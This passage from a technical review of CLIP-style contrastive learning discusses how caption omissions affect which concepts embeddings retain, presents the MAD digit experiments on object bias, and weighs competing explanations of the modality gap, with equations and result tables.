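They also used Causal3DIdent, which has rendered scenes like those in Multimodal3DIdent but with more dependence between concepts. When captions stated only the shape, only the shape was readable. Adding horizontal position to the captions made the object's hue partly predictable, although no caption mentioned it, because the data generator computed hue as a weighted sum of horizontal position, vertical position and a random number. The weights imply that horizontal position alone predicts hue with an R-squared of 0.4, and both positions together with an R-squared of 0.8.

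These experiments provide little evidence about captions that are only occasionally wrong. In MPI3D-Complex, the program redrew each unreliable value with probability 0.9. Size had two possible values, so captions gave the right size 55% of the time. The calculation used above for position gives about 0.005 per pair for size, compared with 0.69 for a reliable two-valued concept. In Causal3DIdent, the program redrew unreliable values for every caption, which made them useless for matching.

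The random-vector simulations are a better test, because a quarter of captions gave the exact value of a misstated concept and the encoders still dropped it. But those embeddings were only large enough for the reliable concepts. Larger ones might have kept the misstated concepts too, as larger embeddings did with the inconsistently named colours in Multimodal3DIdent. The training loss also differed from CLIP's, because it compared images with images and captions with captions as well as images with captions.

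### Lost information or useful invariance

Omitting concepts from captions is a disadvantage when a model is meant to serve many purposes. Cai and colleagues defined four regression tasks whose targets depended on the first three, five, seven and nine concepts. Predictions improved as captions covered more concepts. More data with the same omissions would not help, because the encoders that minimize the alignment-entropy loss would still exclude whatever the captions omitted.

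Omitting a concept from captions can also act as a regularizer by discouraging the model from relying on that concept. Some concepts, such as the background, may change between the model's training images and the images it is later used on. If captions omit or scramble exactly the concepts that change, the theorem implies that the embeddings depend only on the stable ones. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on labels that depended on the first five concepts, then heavily distorted concepts 9 and 10 in new data. Suitable omissions or errors in the captions improved accuracy on the distorted data.

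The test conditions favoured this idea because the labels did not depend directly on the distorted concepts. If a label depends on an unstable concept, omitting that concept from the captions removes information needed to predict the label. Omission also leaves correlations between concepts in place, so a sensitive attribute left out of the captions may still be predictable from the model.

It is harder to say how much of this applies to web data. Cai and colleagues counted mentions of 146 visual concepts in the captions of LAION-400M, a large web dataset. On average, each colour appeared in 2.16% of captions and each photo-editing effect in 0.0118%. Two OpenCLIP models trained on this data generally did better on the groups of concepts that captions mentioned more often. But some of those concepts may be easier to see, and some concepts may be mentioned rarely because they are rare. The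 theorem also assumes that captions always omit the same concepts, whereas web captions mention colour only sometimes. Short captions can also affect the geometry of the shared space, which is a separate issue from which concepts it retains.

### Recovering concepts one by one

All these theorems recover groups of concepts, whereas *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, by Benhamza, Clausel and Tami, aims to recover each concept separately, including those that only one modality contains. Their method trains an autoencoder for each modality, which compresses the input to a few variables and rebuilds it from them. A matching step finds the variables that modalities share, and a penalty favours a sparse graph of causal links between variables.

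The theorem requires, among other things, that causal influence run from shared concepts to modality-specific ones and never the other way. It also requires every modality to have at least one other modality with which it shares nothing. An image and its caption share concepts, so a dataset with only those two modalities cannot meet this condition. The test on Multimodal3DIdent therefore goes beyond what the theorem covers:

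| Method | Mean correlation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CausalVAE, an autoencoder not designed for several modalities | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.35 ± 0.10 |
| Plain multimodal contrastive learning | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.33 ± 0.02 |
| MultiBio, a multimodal method without shared variables | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.01 |
| Multi-view contrastive learning | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.46 ± 0.04 |
| Proposed method | 0.81 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.01 |

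Mean correlation pairs each learned variable with one true concept and averages the correlations, so it is more relevant than R-squared to whether a method recovers individual concepts. The proposed method did no better on mean correlation than the multi-view method of Yao and colleagues, whose theorem guarantees only the recovery of groups of concepts. The proposed method scored slightly higher on R-squared.

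The two columns are also hard to reconcile. If the correlations are ordinary linear ones and the regression used all the learned variables, a mean correlation of 0.81 would imply an average R-squared of at least 0.66 on the same concepts, but the reported value is 0.50. The columns may cover different concepts or use different kinds of correlation.

Plain contrastive learning may score badly here partly because it discards concepts specific to one modality, as it is meant to. The description of the metrics suggests that the averages include these concepts, so a model would lose points for correctly discarding rotation and background colour. An autoencoder has to keep such concepts to rebuild its input, but a contrastive model does not. The gap was even larger in a simulated dataset with two modalities, where plain contrastive learning had an R-squared of 0.29 and the proposed method 0.96.

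### When a missing concept is the right answer

The same mistake is possible when testing interpretability methods. An SAE should not score lower for lacking an atom for a concept that captions never mention, if that concept is independent of everything they do mention. Such concepts can serve as controls.

When concepts are correlated, a probe on the text embeddings is a useful baseline because it shows how well the stated concepts predict one that captions never mention. A probe on the image embeddings would have to be clearly more accurate to suggest that the image encoder kept the omitted concept itself.

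Searching for a concept by its name is even riskier. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) analyses a simplified model with fixed image features and a separately adjustable text embedding for each concept. All concepts that never appear in captions get the same optimal text embedding, because swapping two of them doesn't change the loss and a penalty on the size of the embeddings ensures there is only one optimum. If no caption mentioned teal or crimson, every image would be equally similar to both words, even if the image features separated the two colours perfectly. A real text encoder shares weights between words, so the embeddings would probably differ, but training would not have linked that difference to the colours in the images.

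## Digits with incomplete captions and the modality gap

Captions of similar photos differ in what they leave out. One person writes "a red car" and another writes "a car". In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) studied such omissions with small CLIP models trained on digits. They argue that information imbalance, their term for images containing more than their captions state, causes both the modality gap and object bias. Object bias means that embeddings depend more on which object is present than on attributes such as its colour.

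### The MAD dataset

The Multi-modal Attributes and Digits (MAD) dataset starts from Morpho-MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with controlled deformations. Besides the digit, each image has five attributes: thickness (thickened, thinned or unchanged), swelling (yes or no), fracture (yes or no), size (large or small) and one of seven colours. There are 1,680 combinations of digit and attributes.

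A caption has one token per factor, in random order, such as "yellow-swelling-thickening-9-large-fracture". To create an imbalance, Schrodi and colleagues shortened the captions without changing the images. They always kept the digit but reduced the number of attributes from five down to one. The attributes they kept varied between captions, so three captions with one attribute might be "yellow-9", "swelling-6" and "5-large".

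Shorter captions make the matching task ambiguous. In a batch of 128 pairs with full captions, each image fits an average of 0.08 captions besides its own. With one attribute per caption, it fits about five others, so even a perfect model could not identify the image's own caption for certain.

Both encoders were six-layer transformers with a width of 256. The vocabulary had 28 tokens: ten digits, 16 attribute values, and markers for the start and end of a caption. Training lasted 200 epochs with batches of 128. The researchers tried three learning rates with three random seeds each, kept the rate that gave the best accuracy, and reported averages over the three seeds.

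### Measuring the gap and the bias

The older measure of the gap comes from Liang and colleagues, who described the phenomenon in *Mind the Gap* (2022). It is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

$$\mathrm{L2M} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \right\rVert$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of image $i$ and its caption. L2M can fail to detect serious misalignment. If the image and text embeddings fill the same region but one set is rotated relative to the other, their averages can coincide even though no image is near its caption. L2M also does not account for how spread out the embeddings are, although a distance of 0.5 means more when all the images lie close together.

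Schrodi and colleagues therefore proposed the relative modality gap (RMG). Let $d$ be the cosine distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so $d(x,y) = (1 - x \cdot y)/2$. Then

$$\mathrm{RMG} = \frac{m}{w + m}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i, y_i)$$

where $w$ is the average distance between two different embeddings of the same modality, calculated separately for images and captions and then averaged. RMG is 0 when every image coincides with its caption. It is 0.5 when an image is as far from its own caption as from a random other image.

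If image and text embeddings were scattered at random over the whole sphere, L2M would be close to zero because neither modality would have a region of its own, but RMG would be about 0.5. A high RMG alone therefore does not prove that the modalities have separated.

For object bias, the measure is the Matching Object Attribute Distance (MOAD):

$$\mathrm{MOAD} = \frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\left(s_o^{+} - s_o^{-}\right) - \frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\left(s_a^{+} - s_a^{-}\right)$$

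$O$ is the set of objects (the ten digits in MAD), and $A$ is the set of 16 attribute values. For the digit 4, $s_o^{+}$ is the average similarity between two images of a 4, and $s_o^{-}$ is the average similarity between an image of a 4 and an image of another digit. The attribute terms work the same way. A positive MOAD means that the digit affects similarity more than the attributes do. MOAD for captions uses text embeddings instead.

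The scale is lopsided on MAD. An image encoder that encoded only the digit, and spread the ten digits as far apart as possible, would score 0.56. One that did the same with colour would score only −0.26, because the attribute term averages over all 16 values and nine of them are unrelated to colour.

### Fuller captions reduce both effects

As Schrodi and colleagues added attributes to the captions, the modality gap shrank, object bias fell and accuracy improved. They found the same pattern with different embedding sizes. Since the images never changed, the captions must have caused the differences.

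On MAD, training with the contrastive loss closed a large initial gap whenever captions were complete. This is evidence against Liang and colleagues' explanation of the modality gap. They observed that an untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so two encoders start with separate cones, and they argued that the contrastive loss preserves this separation.

The improvement in accuracy is harder to interpret. Longer captions mention each attribute word more often, so a model trained on them should get better at attributes regardless of how the modality gap changes.

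The researchers also checked whether object bias comes simply from how often words occur in the training data. In captions from the web dataset LAION-2B, attribute words are more common overall than object words, which counts against this idea. To test it directly, they trained models on MAD under four conditions. In condition A, all 26 words were equally frequent. Because there are ten digits but only two sizes, this meant naming the digit in every caption and the size in one caption out of five. In condition D, every caption named the digit and all its attributes, and conditions B and C were in between.

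| Condition | Captions naming colour | Captions naming thickness | Captions naming each other attribute | Image MOAD, 12 dimensions | 15 dimensions | 18 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 20% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| B | 80% | 53% | 47% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| C | 90% | 77% | 73% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| D | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Word frequency cannot explain the bias in condition A, since all words were equally common. In condition D, "large" appeared in half the captions and "4" in a tenth, but the models still favoured digits.

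The last row also shows that omission doesn't fully explain the bias towards digits, since some bias remained in condition D, where every caption named every factor. One likely reason is that the digit is more useful for finding the right caption. Knowing the digit rules out nine captions in ten on average, while knowing the size rules out half. With one randomly chosen attribute per caption, the digit supplies about 69% of the information that an image and its caption share. With all five attributes, it supplies 31%, which is still more than any other factor.

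### Models favour whatever captions always name

Digits might also be special for visual reasons, such as having shapes that are easy to tell apart. To test this, Schrodi and colleagues trained five models, each on captions that always named one factor and added one of the others at random. The factor that was always named differed between models. If it was colour, a caption might read "red-large" or "red-4".

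Each model was biased towards the factor that its captions always named. The researchers adapted MOAD so that any factor could take the place of the object, and the plotted results cover all six factors, including the digit. A CLIP model can therefore have a colour or thickness bias just as it can have an object bias. The bias depends on the probability that a caption mentions a concept when the image shows it. For real photographs, that probability tends to be highest for the main object, because people nearly always name it but vary in which attributes they add.

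In these models, the image encoder was more biased than the text encoder. The text encoder receives a caption such as "red-4" and can encode both words, because the image will certainly show a red 4. The image encoder receives a picture of a large, thick, red 4 with no indication of whether the caption says "red", "large" or "thickening", so it has to produce one embedding that works for all of these captions.

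To roughly estimate the size of the effect, suppose that each word has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and that a caption's embedding is the sum of its word directions, scaled to length one. The image embedding with the highest average similarity to its possible captions then points in the direction of their mean. Every caption names the digit, so an attribute named in only one caption out of five contributes a fifth as much to the mean as the digit does.

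| Attributes named per caption | Digit's share of the caption embedding | Digit's share of the image embedding | Highest average similarity of image and caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 33% | 56% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 25% | 36% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 20% | 24% | 0.92 |
| 5 | 17% | 17% | 1.00 |

The digit accounts for a larger share of the image embedding's squared length than of the caption embedding's until captions are complete, when the difference disappears. A trained text encoder can weight words unequally, so it can raise the similarity by giving less weight to attributes. This would make the text encoder biased too, though less so.

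### Incomplete or unpredictable captions

The calculation works only because the attributes a caption will name can't be predicted from the image. If every caption named only the digit and the colour, the image encoder could drop the other attributes, as in the theorem of Cai and colleagues, and match each caption exactly.

Even the "full" captions in MAD don't describe the handwriting, so two quite different 4s with the same attributes get the same caption. The images still carry more information than the captions, yet the gap closes, so imbalance in the literal sense can't be sufficient for a large gap. The unpredictability of captions seems to matter more, and Schrodi and colleagues use it in their explanation when they write that the encoders cannot determine what the other modality contains.

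In the main experiment, captions that named fewer attributes were also less predictable, so either difference could have caused the modality gap. Training a model on captions that always name the same two attributes would separate these explanations. If unpredictability is the cause, that model should have almost no gap even though its captions are short.

### From limited alignment to a gap

If captions are unpredictable, the alignment of matching pairs soon reaches a limit, as in the table above. Schrodi and colleagues argue that training can then lower the loss only by making mismatched pairs less similar. Every mismatched pair in the CLIP loss consists of an image and a caption, so this pushes images and captions apart. They conjecture that the model separates them along a few dimensions that have little effect on alignment.

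Two dimensions are enough to separate all image embeddings from all text embeddings in trained CLIP models and in SigLIP, which is similar but uses a different contrastive loss. These two dimensions have by far the largest values in the embeddings.

A problem with this argument is that the loss depends only on differences between similarities, so moving all images equally far from all captions does not lower it by itself.

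Schrodi and colleagues also worked out a small example with two images and two captions on a circle. The batch contains each correct pair twice and each wrong pair once, so a third of the captions are wrong. A grid search in 6° steps put the images at 0° and 42° and their captions at 276° and 126°, respectively. Each image is 84° from its own caption, and the images lie on the opposite side of the circle from the average caption. They conclude that the global minimum has a modality gap.

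The same example has another solution without a gap. Each image goes with its own caption two times out of three, so the best the softmax can do is to give the two captions probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. At a temperature of 1, this requires

$$s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{other}} = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

In the arrangement from the grid search, the difference is $\cos 84^\circ - \cos 126^\circ \approx 0.692$. Placing each caption on top of its image, with the two images about 72.1° apart, gives a difference of $1 - \cos 72.1^\circ \approx 0.693$, so the loss is just as low. The grid search did not find this arrangement because its grid included 72° but not 72.1°, and 72° gives 0.691, slightly worse than the first arrangement.

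Without the wrong pairs, a larger difference always lowers the loss. The difference reaches its maximum of 2 only when each caption is on its image and the two images are at opposite points of the circle. So in this example, minimizing the loss with complete captions closes the gap. With wrong captions, solutions with and without a gap can be equally good. This fits the results on MAD but doesn't explain why training ends up with a gap. The starting positions of the two encoders may be part of the reason, as Liang and colleagues suggested.

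In another test without encoders, Schrodi and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of eight-dimensional vectors and adjusted them directly with the CLIP loss. RMG fell from 0.499 to 0.006. This shows that the loss can align pairs almost perfectly when each vector has exactly one right partner. It is weaker evidence that the loss can close a gap between two separate regions, because randomly scattered vectors already have an RMG of about 0.5. Training on MAD tests that better. A small gap can also appear when both inputs are identical, so imbalance is not the only cause.

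### Web captions cut to a half and a quarter

To test whether the result holds beyond digits, Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on CC12M, a dataset of web images with about 9.3 million usable pairs. They trained one model on full captions, one on captions with the first or second half dropped at random, and one on a random quarter of each caption. In their example, "A red cat on a tree with yellow leaves" becomes "cat on a tree with yellow leaves" and then "cat on". All other settings stayed the same, including a ResNet-50 image encoder and 30 epochs of training.

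The gap was smaller for models with longer captions, as on MAD. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that cutting captions is a crude way to remove information, since half the words may contain much more or less than half the content. Cutting also produces fragments and sometimes removes the object, whereas the MAD captions always kept the digit. But the three models differed only in their captions, so the result is experimental evidence that caption content affects the gap in realistic data.

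They also fine-tuned two large pretrained models on 7,805 images with very detailed captions. On MS COCO's photographs and captions, RMG fell from 0.572 to 0.499 for CLIP and from 0.623 to 0.562 for SigLIP. CLIP put the right caption first for 59.2% of images, up from 52.8%, while SigLIP stayed at about 67.6%. Both models got slightly worse at recognising objects in ImageNet. The researchers did not report a comparison run with short captions for the same images, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the detailed captions.

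### Freezing the temperature

On CC12M, the models with full and half captions finished with almost the same validation loss, although the full-caption model was clearly better at retrieval. This led Schrodi and colleagues to look at entropy, which here measures how uncertain the softmax is about the right caption. When captions are unpredictable, a model should be more uncertain, because overconfidence increases its loss.

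CLIP can raise its entropy by raising the learned temperature. It can also change the embeddings, and a gap is one way to do that. Suppose that one coordinate is $a$ for every image and $-a$ for every caption. The embeddings have length one, so the rest of each vector must shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{1-a^2}$. If $u$ and $v$ are the directions of the remaining parts, the similarity becomes

$$s = -a^2 + (1-a^2)\, u \cdot v$$

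The $-a^2$ term is the same for all pairs, so it cancels in the softmax. The factor $1-a^2$ multiplies all differences between similarities. With $a = 0.5$, they shrink to 75% of their original size, which has the same effect as raising the temperature by a third. If $u$ and $v$ average to zero, L2M is $2a$, or 1 in this case.

The researchers took the CC12M model trained on full captions and fine-tuned two copies on quarter captions, which raised the uncertainty of the data. They let one copy adjust its temperature and froze the temperature of the other, so that only its embeddings could change. The two copies reached a similar entropy, and the one with the frozen temperature had a larger gap, as expected if models use the gap to adjust entropy.

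This supports the idea that a gap can substitute for a higher temperature. It also suggests a possible advantage of the gap, because a temperature applies to all pairs while the embeddings can change separately for each image. However, Schrodi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the gap itself causes the change in entropy. By the formula above, the differences would shrink just as much with no gap if images and captions both had the value $a$ in that coordinate. The copies in this experiment came from an already trained model, and enlarging an existing separation may be easier than building up a shared component.

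### Comparisons between pretrained models

The claims about what the gap means for performance rest mostly on correlation. Schrodi and colleagues collected 112 pretrained models and kept 98 after removing redundant, fine-tuned and very weak ones. Across these 98, models with a larger gap tended to perform better, probably because the models also differ in size and training data. Among models trained on the same dataset, the correlation between RMG and performance was negative in seven of ten comparisons, but each group had only 7 to 20 models and most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Among models trained on DataComp-1B, ImageNet accuracy still rose with the gap.

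The findings about object bias in these models are also correlational. Most of the models favoured objects, and those trained on larger datasets did so less. MOAD had no clear relation to accuracy on attributes, so a lower MOAD does not indicate that a model recognises colours or materials better. Models that were more accurate on objects also tended to be more accurate on attributes.

More direct evidence comes from changing the embeddings of a trained model. The researchers used MIT-States, a set of photographs labelled with an object and an adjective, and computed a text direction and an image direction for each word by averaging over many combinations. In CLIP, shifting the text directions by the difference between the image and text averages raised their similarity to the image directions from 0.39 to 0.86, but accuracy on the adjectives barely changed, going from 19.74% to 19.70%. Removing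 the dimensions that differed most between images and captions also narrowed the gap, but retrieval performance dropped sharply and recovered only partly as they removed more dimensions.

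## The modality gap when both inputs are identical

Complete captions shrank the modality gap on the MAD digits, which suggests that the gap comes from images and captions containing different information. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed that difference by training on pairs of identical images. A linear classifier could still separate the two encoders' embeddings, so they proposed the name "contrastive gap".

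### Two image encoders and one set of photographs

Fahim and colleagues replaced the text encoder in the standard CLIP architecture with a second copy of the image encoder that differed only in its random starting weights. They paired each of 2,048 MS COCO photographs with itself. Before training, they fitted a fixed transformation that moved the second encoder's 512-dimensional embeddings into the region occupied by the first encoder's.

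They measured the gap by the distance between the two encoders' average embeddings (L2M) and by linear separability. To measure separability, they trained a linear classifier on 80% of the embeddings to tell which encoder had produced each one, then tested it on the rest.

| | Before training | After 1,200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between averages | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Linear separability | 50% | 100% |
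| Contrastive loss | 4.83 | 0.00 |

The stated batch size is 64, but 1,200 epochs in about 20,000 steps implies roughly 123 pairs per step. The starting loss also fits a batch of 128, since guessing among 128 candidates gives a loss of ln 128, or 4.85.

After training, the embeddings contained a direction that separated the two encoders' outputs, although nothing in the data corresponded to it. A linear probe can therefore find a perfectly readable property that is not a concept in the data.

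The distance between the averages, however, was tiny compared with 0.82 in the original CLIP. An offset of 0.03 on each side is enough for perfect classification if the embeddings otherwise hardly vary in that direction. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) makes the general point that separability depends on how each set of embeddings is spread out as well as on the distance between their averages. The experiment shows that contrastive training can create a consistent difference between two encoders given the same inputs, but not that it creates a gap as large as CLIP's under those conditions.

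### Why the loss tolerates a gap

The offset from the previous section, with every image embedding at $g$ and every text embedding at $-g$ on an otherwise unused axis, also shows when training should widen or close the gap. Write $c_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$ without the offset. The softmax with the offset then equals the softmax without it at a higher temperature $\tau'$:

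$$\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} = \frac{e^{c_{ii}/\tau'}}{\sum_j e^{c_{ij}/\tau'}}, \qquad \tau' = \frac{\tau}{1-g^2}$$

Captions keep their ranking for every image, because all similarities shrink by the same positive factor and shift by the same amount. If the model can lower its temperature by multiplying it by $1-g^2$, the loss doesn't change, so every gap short of the maximum has an equally good solution.

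Even with a fixed temperature, the gap can add almost nothing to the loss. For example, suppose that in a batch of 128, each image matched its caption exactly and was perpendicular to all the others before the offset. With $g = 0.9$, images and captions lie near opposite poles, and a matching pair has a similarity of −0.62. Mismatched pairs have a similarity of −0.81, so at a temperature of 0.01 the loss is still only about 0.0000007.

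The slope of the loss shows which way training pushes the gap:

$$\frac{dL}{dg} = \frac{2g}{\tau}\;\text{average of}\left(c_{ii} - \sum_j p_{ij}\,c_{ij}\right)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the softmax probability that caption $j$ belongs to image $i$, and the average also includes the same expression with images and captions swapped. Once the model matches pairs well, $c_{ii}$ is higher than the weighted average, so the slope is positive and gradient descent reduces $g$. At random initialisation, the correct caption is typically no more similar to the image than any other, but the softmax gives extra weight to captions that happen to be similar, so the bracket is negative on average and the gap grows.

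The slope that closes the gap is also at most $4g/\tau$ times the loss, so little of it remains once the loss is practically zero.

### Separate cones at the start

The oldest explanation is that untrained encoders place their embeddings in separate narrow cones. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the embeddings of different photographs in a randomly initialised ResNet. The effect also appeared when the inputs were pure noise, so it does not come from the data.

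In their toy setting, they passed random 512-dimensional vectors through random multilayer networks. Similarity between the outputs rose quickly with depth when the networks had a nonlinearity, but there was little clustering without one. ReLU has this effect because it makes every coordinate non-negative, so the terms in the dot product of two outputs can't cancel, even if the inputs were perpendicular. For perpendicular inputs, the expected cosine is about $1/\pi$, or 0.32, after one wide random layer without biases, and about 0.49 after two.

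If this account is right, moving the cones together before training should reduce the final gap. Liang and colleagues tested this by training CLIP on MS COCO at a fixed temperature of 0.01. With the usual initialization, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. When they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75. The starting position therefore affected the final gap, but training still produced more than half of the usual gap when the embeddings started close together.

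They therefore also took CLIP's trained embeddings of 5,000 image-caption pairs and measured the loss as they shifted the image and caption sets towards each other. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the existing distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, closing the gap gave a lower loss. A simulation with six pairs on a sphere reproduced this pattern when two of the images were closer to each other's captions than to their own. Without those mismatches, the loss no longer rose as the gap closed.

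The shifting test covers only one path through a very large space of possible embeddings. A minimum on that path may not be a minimum of the loss when every embedding can move separately. The rotation experiment is stronger evidence because training determined how the embeddings moved.

### Getting stuck during training

*Towards understanding the modality gap in CLIP* (Shi, Welle and colleagues, 2023) connects the gap to local minima of the loss, where any small movement increases the loss. Its proof-of-concept experiments used a three-dimensional sphere, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026). If local minima cause the gap, training should sometimes end with matched pairs still far apart, depending on the temperature and where the points started.

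The offset calculation shows that if all pairs already match and differ only by the offset, the loss keeps falling as the gap closes. Any barrier around these minima must therefore come from something else, such as points that would have to pass mismatched neighbours to reach their partners.

In *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation that does not rely on local minima. They assume that images and captions lie in parallel layers at $+g$ and $-g$, as above, and that gradient descent changes both $g$ and the temperature continuously. Their first prediction is that the gap widens at the start of training, when most embeddings are mismatched. They trained CLIP from 100 random initialisations, for ten steps each, on 2,048 MS COCO pairs. The gap grew every time, by about 0.15 on average.

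The second prediction concerns what happens after the pairs match. The model can then lower its loss either by closing the gap or by lowering the temperature, and in their equations the temperature takes over. If the pairs stay matched by at least a fixed margin, the gap after time $t$ is at least of order

$$\frac{1}{(\log t)^2}$$

Squaring the training time, for example from 10,000 to 100 million steps, only reduces this bound to a quarter of its value. In a 10,000-step run, the measured gap followed the predicted curve from about step 100.

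They also trained models on MS COCO at different temperatures, three times each. The average gap was 0.294 with CLIP's learned temperature, and it fell to 0.122, 0.033 and 0.019 with temperatures fixed at 0.04, 0.07 and 0.1. Since the captions were the same, temperature must have a large effect of its own. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 1 closed the gap, although such high temperatures generally reduce performance.

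The equations are less convincing as an account of the gap's exact size. They imply a fixed relation between temperature and gap,

$$\frac{1}{\tau} = \frac{1}{\tau_0}\sqrt{\frac{g_0}{g}}\; e^{(g^2-g_0^2)/4}$$

where $\tau_0$ and $g_0$ are the starting values. CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01. With a starting gap of 1.19, as in the model that Liang and colleagues trained, this relation gives a final gap of about 0.02, far below CLIP's 0.82. Real encoders do not have a separate adjustable number for the offset, so the gap and the temperature need not change at the relative speeds that the equations assume.

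Fahim and colleagues' experiment does not rule out this account. They removed mismatched pairs from the data, but the mismatch Yaras and colleagues describe is between embeddings, and two randomly initialised encoders produce mismatched embeddings even for identical images. The starting loss was close to the value expected from guessing, which confirms that the encoders had not yet matched their inputs.

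According to the slope formula, though, a gap of exactly zero should stay at zero. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) describes a simulation that adjusts the embeddings directly, without encoders, in which gaps that start at zero stay there at every temperature tested. In Fahim and colleagues' run, the averages matched only to two decimal places, so a tiny offset could have grown. An encoder also uses the same weights for all its inputs, so a change made for one image can shift the others in the same direction.

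### Uniformity and unused dimensions

Fahim and colleagues attribute the gap to CLIP's embeddings not being spread evenly enough. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the loss can separate the pairs while the embeddings occupy only a small part of the sphere, and the two encoders can then occupy different parts. If so, a very small space should force the two encoders' embeddings together. When they trained CLIP with three-dimensional embeddings on 1,000 image-caption pairs, each encoder's embeddings started as a cone. The two cones stretched into arcs, then merged as rings, and finally spread over the whole sphere.

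A rough calculation suggests that dimension matters. Removing one of three axes leaves only a circle. If 1,000 embeddings are evenly spaced on it, the similarity between neighbours is only about 0.00002 below that of a perfect match. If they are spread over the full sphere, the difference is about 0.006, or 300 times as large, so the loss strongly favours using the third axis. With 512 dimensions, removing one makes almost no difference, because random directions are nearly perpendicular either way.

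To spread the embeddings out, Fahim and colleagues added terms to the loss. The alignment term is the average squared distance between an image and its caption. The uniformity term, calculated separately for images and captions, is

$$L_{\text{uniform}} = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{-2\lVert x_j-x_k\rVert^2}\right)$$

which falls as embeddings of the same modality move apart. A cross-modal version does the same for images and other images' captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on MS COCO for nine epochs at a temperature of 0.01, with a newly initialised final layer for each embedding size. Each cell below gives linear separability followed by the distance between averages.

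| Dimensions | CLIP loss | With alignment and uniformity | With cross-modal uniformity as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 78%, 0.10 | 59%, 0.07 | 68%, 0.12 |
| 64 | 100%, 0.31 | 65%, 0.07 | 78%, 0.14 |
| 128 | 100%, 0.66 | 73%, 0.08 | 83%, 0.13 |

Under the ordinary loss, the gap grew steadily as embedding size increased. The extra terms mostly closed it and helped with some tasks. At 128 dimensions, adding all three raised accuracy from 42% to 49% on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, and from 13% to 15% on ImageNet. The models did not get better at finding the right caption for an image.

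These results do not establish that low uniformity caused the gap, because two of the added terms penalise a gap directly. For pairs that match apart from the offset, the alignment term equals $4g^2$. The offset also shrinks squared distances within each modality by the factor $1-g^2$, which worsens the uniformity term. The cross-modal term instead favours a gap, since an offset increases the average distance between images and other images' captions. That may be why adding it produced the most evenly spread embeddings at 128 dimensions but a larger gap than the other two terms alone.

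Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, formalize the idea of unused dimensions. They prove that with unlimited pairs and no restrictions on the encoders, the loss is lowest when the two embeddings in every pair coincide and the embeddings cover the sphere evenly. The zero-loss solutions described above can have a gap because a batch contains only a limited number of pairs.

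Yi and colleagues also analysed the loss of the pair at the centres of the two sets. If the embeddings stay in cones that span all dimensions, minimising this loss still leaves no gap. If image and text embeddings are confined to different hyperplanes, it leaves a gap equal to the smallest angle allowed between the planes. They therefore attribute the gap to dimensional collapse, in which embeddings use fewer dimensions than are available. CLIP's embeddings of MS COCO do show such collapse, but the theorem assumes it and does not explain why two encoders trained on identical images would collapse in different ways.

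### Repulsion between whole distributions

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, analyse the distributions of image and text embeddings instead of individual pairs. In a large batch, the denominator of the softmax for an image measures how crowded its surroundings are with captions. The loss therefore favours putting images where there are few captions, apart from their own. Let $\rho_I$ and $\rho_T$ be the densities of image and text embeddings. At low temperature, the loss behaves, up to a constant, like

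$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\mathbb{E}[s_{ii}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(\rho_I)+H(\rho_T)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(\rho_I\Vert\rho_T)+D(\rho_T\Vert\rho_I)\right]$$

The first term rewards alignment and the second rewards spread. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The last term has a minus sign, so it rewards a difference between images and captions.

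Separating images from their captions does not necessarily lower the total loss. Cai, Zhang and colleagues hold the alignment reward at each point fixed while they vary the distributions, but in training, moving images away from their captions also reduces alignment. In the offset example, the reduced alignment cancels the gain from separation, except for the effect on temperature. The repulsion can matter more when the pairing is uncertain, because then no arrangement aligns every pair perfectly.

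Their toy experiment varied that uncertainty. They generated both modalities from the same hidden angle, added random noise to the angle on one side, and used linear encoders to map both onto a circle. As the noise increased, the two distributions of embeddings became more different. They then replaced some MS COCO captions with captions of other images that shared at least one object category. Replacing more captions increased the distance between the average image and text embeddings and worsened retrieval with both image encoders they tried. Identical images have no such uncertainty, so this account predicts a larger gap for captions than for Fahim and colleagues' pairs, but it does not explain why the embeddings from their encoders remained separable.

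### Reconciling the result with complete captions

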